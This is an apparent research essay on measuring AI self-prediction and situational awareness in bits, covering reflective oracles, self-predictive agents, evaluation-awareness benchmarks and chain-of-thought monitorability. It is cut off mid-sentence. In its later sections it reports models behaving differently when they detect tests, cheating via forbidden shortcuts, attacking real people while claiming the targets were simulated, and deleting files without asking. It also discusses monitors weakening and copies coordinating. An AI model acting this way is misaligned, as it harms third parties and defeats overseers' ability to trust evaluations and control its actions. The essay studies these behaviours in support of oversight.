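The paradox disappears if the prediction can be a probability and the agent can randomise. Let $q$ be the predicted probability that the agent acts, and $a(q)$ the actual probability once it has read the prediction. A contrary agent follows the rule

$$a(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q<\tfrac12\\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } q=\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if } q>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

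A prediction $q$ is consistent if $a(q)=q$. The agent always acts when the prediction is 0.3 and never acts when it is 0.7, so neither prediction is consistent. The only consistent prediction is 0.5, and it requires the agent to decide by tossing a fair coin.

That prediction is perfectly calibrated, since the agent acts in half of all cases. But it carries 0 bits of information about the act, because its log loss of 1 bit equals the act's entropy. A forecast of 0.3 would do worse, with a log loss of 1.74 bits.

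The value of one half comes from the agent's threshold. If the agent instead acts whenever the prediction is below 0.8, the only consistent prediction is 0.8. Entropy and log loss are then both 0.72 bits, so the prediction again carries no information. Such predictions can be informative only across situations with different thresholds. If the threshold is 0.1 in half of all situations and 0.9 in the other half, the consistent predictions carry 0.53 bits on average. However, anyone who knows the threshold in each situation already has this information.

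Most agents are probably less contrary. If the probability of acting, $a(q)$, changes smoothly with the prediction $q$, a consistent prediction always exists, because the graph of $a(q)$ must meet the line $a=q$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time after reading that it never refuses, and 20% of the time after reading that it always does. If the rate falls linearly between these points, the consistent prediction solves $q=0.6-0.4q$, which gives about 43%.

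### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues extend this solution to all programs at once. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A query consists of a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The program $M$ may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle has to satisfy two rules:

$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the oracle returns 1}$$

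$$P(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the oracle returns 0}$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the oracle may respond at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies both rules for every program that is certain to finish with a 0 or a 1.

A program can ask a reflective oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, and then return the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so the program returns 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were above one half, the oracle would have to return 1, so $r$ would be one and $1-r$ would be zero. If $1-r$ were below one half, the oracle would have to return 0, so $r$ would be zero and $1-r$ would be one. Both cases are contradictions, so $r$ must be one half. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form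 (Un)Known Games*, point out that this holds for every reflective oracle.

The random responses stop a program from learning its own probability exactly. The program can narrow the probability down with repeated queries, but it can't confirm an exact value and then act to make that value wrong. Two players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best move in Matching Pennies play heads and tails equally often. More generally, such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

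Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge on the right values, although no one can tell how close they are at any point. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one oracle, but they consider the assumption more sensible for a single agent that models both itself and its environment.

### Learning about one's own beliefs

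A reflective oracle provides consistent predictions from the start, while a logical inductor has to learn them. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will do, and revises them each day. We can think of the probabilities as market prices, which must be set so that no efficient trading strategy can exploit them.

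A logical inductor is itself a program, so some of these statements are about its own probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that the inductor learns to recognise any pattern in its current beliefs that can be written down efficiently, with an error that shrinks to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover probabilities within a small margin of the pattern's boundary.

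That margin matters for paradoxical statements. Suppose a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks you about this claim: "At 10 tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and makes it false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability drops below 80% and makes it true. A logical inductor's probability for such a statement converges on the threshold, here 80%, and stays so close to it that the inductor can't predict which side of the threshold the scan will show.

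*Logical Induction* (2016) considers how a logical inductor handles statements about its own later beliefs, such as "my future probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that its future probability will be exactly 0.5, it gives the statement a very low probability, because the statement is then false. If it learns only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the statement a probability of about 0.5, because the statement's truth depends on decimal places that the inductor can't predict. For ordinary statements, the inductor defers to its later probabilities. If it learns that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%.

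These guarantees apply only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes. A logical inductor also uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

### Agents that predict their own next moves

For an agent that does make decisions, self-prediction has a practical use, because the value of a move depends on what the agent does afterwards. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, deals with this by searching through all possible future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns from its own record how it tends to act. At each step, it chooses

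$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q(h,a)$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ after the history $h$ and then behaving as the self-model predicts.

If the self-model gives some probability to an inferior action, avoiding that action lets the agent do better than predicted. The self-model then learns from this choice, and the agent may improve on the new prediction too. Catt and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

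One assumption is that the agent's real policy, its rule for choosing actions, is among the policies that the self-model considers. If that policy has an initial weight of $w$, the self-model gives any record of actions at least $w$ times the probability that the real policy gives it. The self-model's total excess log loss, over all time, is therefore at most

$$\log_2\frac1w\ \text{bits}$$

With a weight of one in a million, this is only about 20 bits. But adding the agent's policy to the list changes the self-model and therefore the agent's choices, so the listed policy may no longer be the one the agent follows.

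Wyeth and colleagues avoid this circularity by using a reflective oracle, which lets them construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI. They do not resolve a second, more technical assumption about the actions the agent doesn't take. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests having the agent occasionally act at random, and offers a proof that this version becomes nearly optimal without such assumptions.

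In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) treat the agent as part of the world it predicts, so its own actions become evidence about other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, an agent playing against an exact copy can reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate. They also prove that an agent that starts out favouring simple worlds always expects some mutual information between its own policy and its environment, because a world whose agents resemble each other takes fewer bits to describe.

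An agent like this can use its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents, and it can also learn about itself by observing them. Accurate self-prediction would then not require privileged access.

### Announcing an act and then doing it

An agent can also make its predictions come true. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to announce "I will press the button" or "I won't", and always does what it announced. The announcement carries 1 bit of information about the act, the maximum for a yes-or-no choice, even though the agent could only have guessed before the toss what it would do.

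Another agent might have decided in advance and then reported its decision accurately. If it presses the button half the time, the joint distribution of announcements and acts is the same for both agents, and so is the mutual information. A high score may therefore measure commitment instead of self-knowledge, though people who rely on the agent may value commitment more.

Self-fulfilling predictions also leave open which act will occur. If an agent acts whenever the predicted probability that it will act is above one half and refrains whenever it is below, predictions of 0 and 1 both come true, with a log loss of zero. The predictor's choice between them therefore determines what the agent does.

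A 2026 proposal for AI systems that work by prediction uses this effect to define an agent's actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the agent believes them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it leads the agent to grab the glass. A goal is a belief that the agent expects to come true and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" can be a goal, but "the sun will rise" can't, because the sun rises whatever the agent does. On this definition, an agent may predict its own actions correctly only because it carries out its predictions.

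The proposal has several acknowledged gaps. Its simple definition doesn't separate actions from their consequences, because believing in a consequence, such as "I will be hydrated", also makes it more likely. The suggested fix is to count as actions only the smallest set of beliefs through which the agent affects everything else. The definition of goals doesn't yet cover ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. The proposal also lacks a full mathematical model, which leaves open how to resolve circular dependencies if parts of the predictor predict one another.

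### Scoring well by becoming monotonous

If we reward an agent for predicting itself accurately, it can improve its score by doing the same thing every time. The following agents each choose among four options and predict their own choices as well as possible. All values are in bits per choice.

| Behaviour | Entropy of the choice | Log loss | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
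| A random option each time | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All four options in a fixed cycle | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Log loss alone can't distinguish the first agent from the third. The information in the last column is entropy minus log loss, so the monotonous agent scores zero even though its forecasts are perfect. Predictive information is a similar difference, the entropy of the future minus its entropy given the past. A robot that stands still has no predictive information in its movements, and neither does one that moves completely at random.

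Subtracting removes the reward for monotonous behaviour, but an agent can still score highly by following a varied but predictable routine, like the fixed cycle in the table.

### Robots that maximise predictive information

Some robotics researchers have used predictive information as a drive for robots without a task. They usually simplify it to the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next. In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) simulated two-wheeled robots, alone and in chains of three or five. The controllers received only the wheels' speeds, sorted into four ranges, so the mutual information could be at most 2 bits per wheel.

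After about 27 hours of simulated time, a single robot with a separate controller for each wheel reached 1.80 bits. When it drove straight, its wheels alternated between two neighbouring speeds. At the slower speed, a wheel had a 5% chance of changing direction instead of speeding up again. The alternation made the next speed easy to predict, and the occasional reversals brought all four speeds into use. This routine was much like the fixed cycle in the table.

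Chains with a controller for each wheel scored only 0.80 and 0.84 bits per wheel, but they explored their surroundings sooner than the single robot did. The controllers could communicate only through the physical links between the robots. Each wheel tended to keep its direction, and a chain turned back only if several wheels reversed together, so longer chains kept going for longer. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a rise in predictive information doesn't by itself show how a robot's behaviour has changed.

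In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) used a version of the measure that covers only a short time window, because a robot that keeps developing new behaviour has no stable long-run statistics. They simulated a ring-shaped robot with 18 joints, each with its own controller. It began to roll, climbed over obstacles and turned back at walls, but stopped when they switched off the learning rule. A humanoid robot developed different controller settings on flat ground, on a high bar, in a narrow pit and hanging from a spring, although no one had given it a goal.

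Martius and colleagues expected behaviour somewhere between order and chaos. Chen and Prokopenko (2024) note in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* that drives of this kind sometimes, but not always, bring a system to the critical point between order and disorder.

Predictive information is also a poor substitute for a specific goal. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, trained a simulated six-legged robot to walk, using the reward

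$$r=(\text{speed})^{\xi}\times(\text{information})^{1-\xi}$$

Montúfar and colleagues ran each of five settings 30 times. With $\xi$ at 0 or 0.25, so that information dominated, the robot didn't learn to walk fast. With speed as the only reward, some runs went well, but more than half made no significant progress. The best results came from $\xi=0.75$, which gives information a weight of 25%. They suggest that the information term smooths out poor solutions in which learning would otherwise get stuck. Two earlier studies had less encouraging results. One added the two rewards, and predictive information helped at first but led to weaker results in the long run. The other multiplied them, as Montúfar and colleagues did, and found no substantial benefit.

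All of these robots raised their scores by changing their behaviour to control their future sensor readings. This doesn't require information about what they would have done otherwise.

### Separating knowledge from control

To measure self-knowledge, researchers have to prevent the prediction from influencing the behaviour, or measure how much it does. Collecting the prediction and the behaviour in separate runs prevents direct influence, but only if nothing carries the prediction from one run to the other, such as a memory file or further training on the model's own statements.

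Even with separate runs, a model can make itself more predictable by giving the same answer nearly every time. The model in the earlier example correctly predicts 80% of its evenly split answers, and its predictions carry 0.28 bits of information. Suppose that after further training, it gives the same answer 95% of the time and predicts 96% of its answers correctly. Its accuracy is higher, but its answers now have only 0.29 bits of entropy, and Fano's inequality guarantees only that its predictions carry at least 0.04 bits. A fair comparison needs test prompts on which the answers have similar entropy before and after training, as in Binder and colleagues' control for their behaviour-change experiment.

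The most direct test is to show the model a randomly chosen prediction, presented as its own, and see whether the model conforms to it. The prediction is chosen without any knowledge of the model, so any information it carries about the model's behaviour must come from its influence on that behaviour.

Suppose a model chooses two options equally often and its prediction errors are split evenly between them. When it predicts and acts in separate runs, its predictions are right 60% of the time, which gives 0.03 bits of information about its choice. When it sees its own prediction before acting, its action matches the prediction 95% of the time, which gives 0.71 bits. If it also follows random predictions 94% of the time, those give 0.67 bits, so influence alone could account for nearly all of the 0.71. If it ignored the random predictions, the 0.71 bits would be better evidence of self-knowledge.

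Researchers should report the match rate as well as the number of bits, because the bits alone don't distinguish an agent that always conforms to the prediction from one that always does the opposite.

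## Can these measures capture situational awareness?

A model could predict all its own answers and still not know whether it is in a test. Situational awareness includes knowing this, along with which model is running, the date and who is reading the output. We can also express this knowledge in bits, but only by comparing the model's behaviour in different circumstances, and most published figures cover only one set of circumstances.

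### Knowing the world and knowing one's place in it

Suppose you know every physical fact about the universe, past, present and future, but not which person you are or what time it is. If someone then tells you, you seem to learn something, although you already had all the physical facts. Those facts make up a world model, while the new information is indexical, meaning that it is about who, where and when you are.

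Bits are a good way to measure this distinction. A model might know that 1,000 copies of it are running and that ten of them are in tests. Before reading its prompt, it would have 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is in a test and about 10 bits about which copy it is. Learning more about the copies as a group would not reduce either figure.

Some AI safety researchers regard situational awareness as mainly, or even only, a matter of indexical information. To deceive its developers, a model would need both a good world model and information about whether its actions affect the real world or a simulation. Developers can't easily give up the world model, because it makes the system useful, but keeping the system uncertain about its own position might reduce its usefulness much less.

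One objection is that the distinction disappears if everything is physical. A perfect world model would already predict how every brain and computer responds to every input, so a conscious feeling of "I am this one" could not change anything. A milder version of the objection keeps the distinction without the metaphysics. A decision-making program runs on particular hardware, receives particular inputs and acts through particular channels, and knowledge of these is local, unlike knowledge that holds everywhere. This version is enough for measurement because an experimenter can record and vary all of these.

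Another objection is that nobody can know the whole future and still be able to change it. A similar problem arises with the contrary agent, which reads a prediction and does the opposite. A possible reply is that a complete quantum description of the universe would already include everything the agent might do. Acting would then only narrow down which of the agents in the description it could be.

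Two further objections are about safety. A model could steer events with only rough indexical information, since it can infer a lot about where its answer will end up from a request for help with an advertising campaign. A model with no indexical information might still obey a person who asked it to seize power for them. These are good reasons to doubt that lacking this information would make a model safe, but they don't affect whether we can measure how much of it a model lacks.

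### Bits about a circumstance

Let $C$ be the circumstance we care about, such as test or real use. Let $P$ now be everything the model has read, $H$ its hidden states and $S$ its statement. If the circumstance affects the model only through what it reads, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(C;S)\le I(C;H)\le I(C;P)$$

The same limits apply to the model's behaviour in that run. The upper limit depends on the test, not the model. If a test copies real use perfectly, $I(C;P)$ is zero, and even the most capable model has 0 bits of information about whether it is being tested. A rise in measured awareness can therefore mean that models are more perceptive or that tests are less realistic. Researchers have to give every model the same tests to tell which.

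The date works the same way. Suppose a company keeps a model in service for 24 months and each month is equally likely. The uncertainty about the month is 4.6 bits, and the weights can't reduce it, because they stay the same throughout. A prompt that reveals the quarter provides 3 bits.

We need several models to measure information about which model is running, because a single model's identity never varies. If researchers pick one of four models at random and each model would give its own name, the answers carry 2 bits of information about which one was picked. If two of the four would give the same name, the answers carry 1.5 bits.

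### Why a rate in tests is not enough

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an account of its tests of new models. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI reported that in 96% of test episodes a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

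That sounds like strong awareness, but the number of bits depends on how often the model has the same thought in real use, for which the news report gives no figure. If tests and real use are equally common, the possible results are:

| Has the thought in tests | Has the thought in real use | Information about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 0 bits |
| 96% | 50% | 0.22 bits |
| 96% | 4% | 0.76 bits |

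In the top row, the model just treats everything as suspicious, while in the bottom row it has most of the 1 bit of available information.

The result also depends on how common tests are. If only one conversation in a hundred is a test, the rates in the bottom row give 0.04 of a possible 0.08 bits, and the model is right only about one time in five when it suspects a test. Researchers should therefore state the share of tests they assume, and an even split between tests and other conversations makes studies easier to compare.

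Considering whether something is a test is also different from believing that it is one. The model's stated probability that it is being tested would be more informative, because we could score it with log loss like any other forecast.

A figure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 has the same gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. This measure is more relevant than a count of passing thoughts about being tested, but it also covers only tests. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

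### A study with both conditions

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They gave these to 12 models and asked each one up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a test suite. A transcript's score is the share of "test" answers.

They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If test and real transcripts were equally common and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, these values would correspond to about 0.16 and 0.40 bits. This conversion is crude because the scores are averages of a few yes-or-no answers, but it suggests that even the best of these models had less than half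 of the one available bit.

The plain rates look quite different. For some benchmarks, the average score across three leading models was above 0.83. But in a separate experiment, transcripts of real use also scored between 0.41 and 0.60 on average, depending on which model wrote the replies. Taken at face value, those rates give only 0.05 to 0.14 bits. The two experiments used different questions and partly different models, so I wouldn't rely on the exact values.

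They do illustrate how models can recognise tests at a high rate while their answers give little information about whether a conversation is a test, since the models also mistook about half of the real conversations for tests.

Li and colleagues also found that the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and that every judge rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. If a study takes its real conversations from one model and its tests from another, a judge can therefore score well by recognising a writing style. Conditional mutual information corrects for this. If $G$ is the model that wrote the transcript, $I(S;C\mid G)$ measures only the judge's information about the circumstance beyond what the style reveals.

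The judges also read finished transcripts, and their scores differed little between text from their own model family (0.50 on average) and text from others (0.52). Recognising that a conversation looks like a test takes knowledge of the world, which a model taking part in the conversation still has to apply to itself. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked directly, provided the models answer honestly.

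### Hidden states, statements and behaviour

A model's hidden states, statements and behaviour can carry very different amounts of information about the same circumstance. Bits in the hidden states show that the information is available inside the network, bits in the statements show that the model reports it, and bits in the behaviour show that it affects what the model does. For example, a model can detect a test without mentioning it, or report that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic describes awareness of evaluation in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

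In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the hidden states of six open models with the models' statements. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired hidden states to get a direction in each layer, along which they could place any other prompt. At the best layer, this direction separated real chats from the questions of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to about 0.09 bits.

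The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Another model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of their answers to 1,000 questions from the honesty test. The mutual information between a question's position along the direction and the judge's rating was below 0.06 bits, about the same as for a random direction.

The ratings behind that last figure were so uniform that their entropy was only about a third of a bit for the most talkative model and 0.02 bits for the least, so there was little information to share. The comparison shows that the direction doesn't predict which test questions make a model speak up. But because all 1,000 questions came from a test, it can't show how many bits the statements carry about test versus real use.

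The direction does have some influence. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the hidden states of several models towards the "evaluator" side, the models more often talked about being evaluated. The distinction was also present in Olmo models that had been trained only to predict text and not yet as assistants, which fits the idea that part of it is ordinary knowledge about kinds of text.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and openly tentative experiment on behaviour. The task tempted Claude models to take a forbidden shortcut, and in one version an extra line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, so whether it cheated gave about 0.09 bits of information about whether the line was there. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the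 rates were 57% and 53%, or about 0.001 bits. Both versions of the task were tests, so the experiment shows that Fable 5.2 uses this information when it is in the prompt, but does not show that it can detect a test without being told.

Behaviour that carries little information about a situation doesn't prove that the model is unaware of it either. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulations. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers therefore showed a distinction that was missing from its actions.

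### What the model is told and what is true

A prompt can describe a model's situation incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet.

Let $T$ be what the prompt says about the circumstance. If prompts are right 90% of the time, and tests and real use are equally common, a model that repeats the prompt has 0.53 bits of information about its circumstance without being perceptive. $I(S;C\mid T)$ is zero for this model and positive for one that uses other evidence. To measure it, researchers need both tests and real use, each with correct and incorrect descriptions. Telling a model in real use that it is being tested is risky, so the real-use condition would have to be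 harmless work.

### What an ideal observer would infer

We can use belief states to calculate how much a model could know. Suppose an artificial detail, such as a placeholder company name, appears in one in five test messages and one in twenty messages in real use. An observer who starts with even odds should put the probability of a test at 80% after one message with such a detail and 94% after two in a row. Researchers could train a small network on such conversations and look for these probabilities in its hidden states, as Shai and colleagues did with their three-state source.

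In 2024, someone asked researchers in computational mechanics, the field that causal states come from, how they might formalise situational awareness. One of them replied that they had the beginnings of an account, but it was too vague to share. The group's later work on mixed sources and separate beliefs is useful here, since "test" and "real use" could be two sources in a mixture. But those beliefs are about where a text comes from, and a theory of situational awareness would also have to explain how a model comes to treat one of the things in its world model as itself.

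### Does self-prediction bring situational awareness with it?

In principle, a model could have either ability without the other. A 2022 taxonomy describes a hypothetical model that has read so much about itself, including analyses of its internals, that it predicts its own inner workings better than those of other models. Yet it has no concept of itself, so it treats facts about the model with its name like any other facts. A second hypothetical model knows that it is the assistant described in its training data, and acts accordingly, but has no access to its own inner workings.

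Researchers could use bits to test for situational awareness. They could toss a coin to decide whether a model's training data will include a statement that the model with its name always answers a certain question in French. The data would contain no examples of such answers. If the model's answers to questions about the named model carry 1 bit of information about the coin toss and its own behaviour carries 0, it has learned the fact but doesn't apply it to itself.

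The best-known broad test is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024. Its more than 13,000 questions fall into seven categories. The model has to answer factual questions about language models and its own influence on the world, recognise its own writing, tell whether a text comes from a test or from real use, and follow instructions that depend on what it is. In one task, it has to predict its own next token.

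Binder and colleagues tested their self-prediction models on this dataset. Self-prediction training improved results on the token-prediction task but not consistently on the others. Since that task is itself a form of self-prediction, the models seem to have learned a fairly specific skill. This result fits poorly with the five-level ladder in *The Reasoning Trap*, which has self-prediction at the top, because a ladder suggests that a model at the top has also reached the lower levels. Self-prediction and situational awareness could still grow together as models become more capable in general. Testing that would require measuring both in many models.

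The one firm connection to situational awareness is that a model that behaves differently in tests needs to know whether it is being tested to predict itself well. In the shortcut experiment, a forecaster who knows Fable 5.2's cheating rates with and without the extra line, but not whether the line is present, has a log loss of 0.73 bits. Knowing whether the line is present reduces this to 0.65. Because mutual information is symmetric, the gain equals the 0.09 bits of information that the behaviour carries about the line. For Fable 5.1 the gain is almost nothing, so that model could be unaware of the line and predict its own cheating about as well.

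### One score or several?

An overall score has obvious attractions. Developers could follow it from one model to the next, and bits provide a common unit, so the total isn't arbitrary in the way that an average of seven accuracies is. For two circumstances, the chain rule gives

$$I(S;C_1,C_2)=I(S;C_1)+I(S;C_2\mid C_1)$$

and the same works for any number of them.

But the total counts every bit equally. In the 24-month example, a model that knows which quarter it is but can't recognise tests scores 3 bits, while a model that recognises every test but has no idea of the date scores 1, although anyone who relies on safety tests should worry more about the second model. The total also rises whenever someone adds a circumstance with many possible values.

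Even the distinction between a test and real use may be too coarse to measure with a single number. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks built from realistic work. It almost never said that the motivation behind a transcript was to measure the model's performance, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, more than 89% of its answers pointed to an evaluation. A transcript can be both a realistic task and part of a benchmark, and a model might respond to one of these facts but not the other.

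A profile that lists each circumstance separately, with figures for hidden states, statements and behaviour, avoids these problems but requires many more measurements. It should also include some combinations of circumstances. Knowing that a test is under way and knowing who will read the results may each change little, but a model that knows both can tailor its behaviour to a particular reader.

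## What could such measures contribute to oversight?

A full profile of what a model knows about itself takes many measurements, and people who oversee AI systems are the most likely to need one. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to monitor a system is to have another AI model read its actions and its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task.

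Written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening. According to 凤凰网, their tests showed that models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) expect the trend to continue as models become more capable, though they call their own measures imperfect.

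In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's latest risk report using only the company's internal version of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Outside reviewers in this position depend on what the company chose to measure, so they would benefit from measures with a fixed definition.

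### How far to trust a model's reports about itself

Binder and colleagues hope that developers could one day ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of analysing its inner workings. Atkinson and colleagues say such self-reports would be especially valuable when a model's output is too long or complicated for people to understand, when a behaviour is too rare to observe reliably, and when the question is about reasoning that happens only inside the model.

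To decide how far to trust a model's predictions about itself, an overseer needs to compare many of them with what the model did in separate runs. Suppose a coding model deletes files without asking in 20% of test tasks. When it predicts that it will, it does so 60% of the time, and when it predicts that it won't, it still does so 10% of the time. Each prediction then carries, on average, 0.15 bits of information about whether the model will delete files. The predictions are useful because a "no" halves the risk, but a "no" is still wrong one time in ten, which is too often to leave valuable files unprotected.

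The overseer also has to check whether the statements add anything to other evidence. If the overseer can separate safe tasks from risky ones just as well from the task description alone, the statements may add nothing.

A model's track record can cover only questions whose answers we can check, but we most want its reports on things we can't check, such as its goals. Accurate predictions about whether it will delete files are weak evidence that it describes its goals correctly.

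Atkinson and colleagues' internal test could help with oversight because it compares the parts of the network that matter for making choices with the parts that matter for reporting them. Nobody has to check or even understand the report, so the test would work on a report in an unknown language. But the scores varied widely among models with accurate reports. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate model would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues say the test separates groups of models, not individual models, and that a low score is not strong evidence against a model's reports.

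### Tracking self-knowledge from version to version

A model's self-knowledge could also be dangerous. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might examine the limits of its own knowledge to work out how people are testing or using it. They also warn that copies of a model might coordinate without communicating.

Self-prediction could help copies of a model coordinate. Consider two copies of the model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If they answer independently, they match in 46% of cases. If both are trying to match, and each correctly predicts that "cat" is its most common answer, both can say "cat" and match every time, because a copy that predicts itself also predicts the other. The mutual information between their answers to this prompt is zero in both cases, because the answers are independent in the first and constant in the second, so researchers would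 have to report the match rate as well.

Developers could measure self-prediction in every new version and look for jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Repeated measurements could reveal a sudden change in capabilities, provided that each version gets the same prompts and gives about equally varied answers. If the score measures the model's advantage over an outside observer, the observer must also stay the same.

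Each version of the model should also get the same amount of help to show what it can do. GPT-4o became much better at predicting itself after being trained to do so, so a developer who tests only models without this training could badly underestimate how well they can learn to predict themselves.

It is less clear what a developer should do when the score rises. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to predict their own behaviour were no better at coordinating with copies of themselves. A higher score may also be desirable, since it means the model's reports contain more information. Limiting self-knowledge would therefore restrict something overseers want. If the worry is coordination, it makes more sense to test it directly and treat self-prediction as supporting evidence.

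### Comparing a model's statements with its hidden states

When a model answers a question about its own behaviour, researchers can train a predictor, or reader, on the hidden states behind the answer and compare its forecasts with the answer itself. The gap is

$$G=L(B\mid S)-L(B\mid H)$$

where $L(B\mid S)$ is the log loss of the best available forecast of the behaviour from the model's statement, and $L(B\mid H)$ is the log loss of the reader.

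In the earlier example, the model refuses 30% of test prompts, and a reader of its hidden states predicts refusal with a log loss of 0.50 bits. If the best forecast from the model's statements has a log loss of 0.83 bits, the gap is 0.33 bits. The hidden states then evidently contain information about refusal that the statements don't, and one possible reason is that the model withheld it.

A model's hidden states normally contain more information about its future behaviour than its own statement does, so a gap between the two isn't suspicious by itself. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden states must contain at least as much information as the statement computed from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* urges researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

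One innocent explanation for the gap is that the reader is powerful. Hidden states contain the prompt in some form, so a large reader trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn which prompts lead to refusals and make a prediction that the model itself never computed. To check for this, researchers can train an equally powerful reader on the text of the prompt alone. If that reader has a log loss of 0.60 bits, 0.23 bits of the gap could come from what the reader learned about prompts. Only the remaining 0.10 bits depend on something that the network has made easier to extract.

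Another innocent explanation is that the model reports its preferences poorly, like Atkinson and colleagues' models that chose well but described their preferences badly, though nobody had trained them to hide anything. In these models, the components that mattered most for choosing were in layer 49, and those for reporting were in layer 38. In models with accurate reports, both were in layer 38. The researchers suspect that the models with poor reports store their preferences too late in the network for the reporting components to use them. Consistent with this, a 40-layer model reported its preferences badly when they trained all its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

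Two smaller models even gave reports that tended to run opposite to their choices. From the outside, this could easily look like deception.

We would expect a model that is merely poor at reporting to have similar gaps on harmless topics. A gap that appears only where the truth would reflect badly on the model is more worrying. But developers train models to be cautious about those topics, which could produce the gap without any intent to withhold.

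A small gap can also be misleading, because the reader may be too weak to find the information that is there. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and split a monitor's shortfall into two errors. The monitor may predict the model's output wrongly, or it may predict the output correctly but fail to recognise it as, say, cheating. They expect the second error to be the bigger problem with current models.

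They also prove a limit on what any such monitor can gain. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the written reasoning and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for. Compared with the best guess from the prompt alone, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most

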